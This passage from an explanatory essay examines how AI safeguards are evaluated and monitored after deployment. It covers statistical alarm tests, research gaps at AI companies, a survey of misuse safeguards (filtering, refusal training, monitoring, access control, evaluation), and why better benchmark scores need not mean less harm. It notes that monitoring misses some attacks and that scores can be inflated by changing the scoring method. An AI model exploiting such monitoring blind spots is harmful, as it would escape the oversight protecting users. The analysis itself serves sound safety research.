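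They propose a formal test. Let *M* be a tool's performance and *τ* the largest drop that its users would tolerate. The monitoring team raises an alarm if the data show that

*M*(before deployment) − *M*(after deployment) > *τ*

This assumes that the tool still works until the data show otherwise, so a team with little data will rarely raise an alarm. For a safeguard against serious harm, the opposite assumption seems better. Drug researchers use it in non-inferiority trials, where a new treatment counts as worse than the old one until the data rule out a drop larger than *τ*. Both versions require someone to determine the right answers after deployment, which Dolin and colleagues say is often slow, costly or impossible. Their paper covers only tools that make predictions, such as diagnoses, and leaves out language models.

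AI companies' own research has a similar imbalance. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly studied alignment and testing, which come before release, while their attention to deployment problems such as bias declined. The paper also found large gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation and features that make products persuasive or addictive. Counting papers misses whatever companies study privately. OpenAI's work on deployment simulation appeared after the period the paper covered, but it is an exception and provides little evidence about the rest of the industry.

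For extreme misuse, meaning help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, the fullest survey is GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026). It covers five practices:

- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- training the model further, for example to refuse
- monitoring its use
- controlling who has access to it
- evaluating it before release

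For each of the five practices, the survey describes which developers use it and what evidence supports it. RE-AIM also separates these two questions, as adoption and effectiveness. Four of the practices can prevent harm directly. The fifth, evaluation, only informs decisions about the others. It takes place before release, although its results can guide later improvements. Monitoring is therefore the main source of information about what happens in use, but it can't count the attacks it misses.

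### Whether better scores mean a safer system

Without evidence from use, developers and regulators mostly rely on safeguards' test scores. Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in a September 2026 paper that better safeguard scores do not show that a deployed system is safer. Their conclusion is easy to check with arithmetic. Let *N* be the number of harmful outputs that would reach people without a filter, *c* the share of them that the filter covers, and *s* its score, the share it stops of those it covers. The harm that remains is

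*H*₁ = *N* × (1 − *c* × *s*)

Suppose *s* rises from 90% to 95%. With full coverage, the share that gets through falls from 10% to 5%, so *N* would have to double to cancel the improvement. With 80% coverage, the share falls only from 28% to 24%, so a 17% rise in *N* would be enough. A new model with more dangerous knowledge, or an increase in users, could easily cause a rise of that size.

The filter would still prevent more harm than before. If *N* rises from 100 to 117, it would prevent 89 harmful outputs instead of 72. So Wu, Zhang and Yu are right about the safety of the system, but their conclusion doesn't apply to the protective effect *P*. If *N* and *c* stay the same and the score holds in use, a better score does mean more protection and less harm.

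A better safety score may not mean that a model is safer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks by combining their questions and scoring methods in different ways. The choice of scoring method affected the results more than the choice of questions did, so a developer could report a better score by changing the scoring method and leaving the model as it was. The benchmarks measured concrete kinds of harm reasonably well, but did much worse with harms that depend on values or context. A better score for refusing to help build a weapon is therefore stronger evidence of improvement than a better score for avoiding manipulation, for example.

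*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Wu, Zhang and Yu's, that safeguards in the model are necessary but not sufficient for safety, but its argument is about who may call a system safe. It objects that developers choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards, although society should decide which risks are tolerable. It explicitly leaves open how well safeguards work, so it adds no evidence on whether scores predict harm.

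In OpenAI's data, results on the difficult self-harm prompts changed in the same direction as results in production, but by more. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4's perfect test result did not hold in production. A regulator who sees only that a score has improved has some reason to expect less harm, but can't tell how much less.
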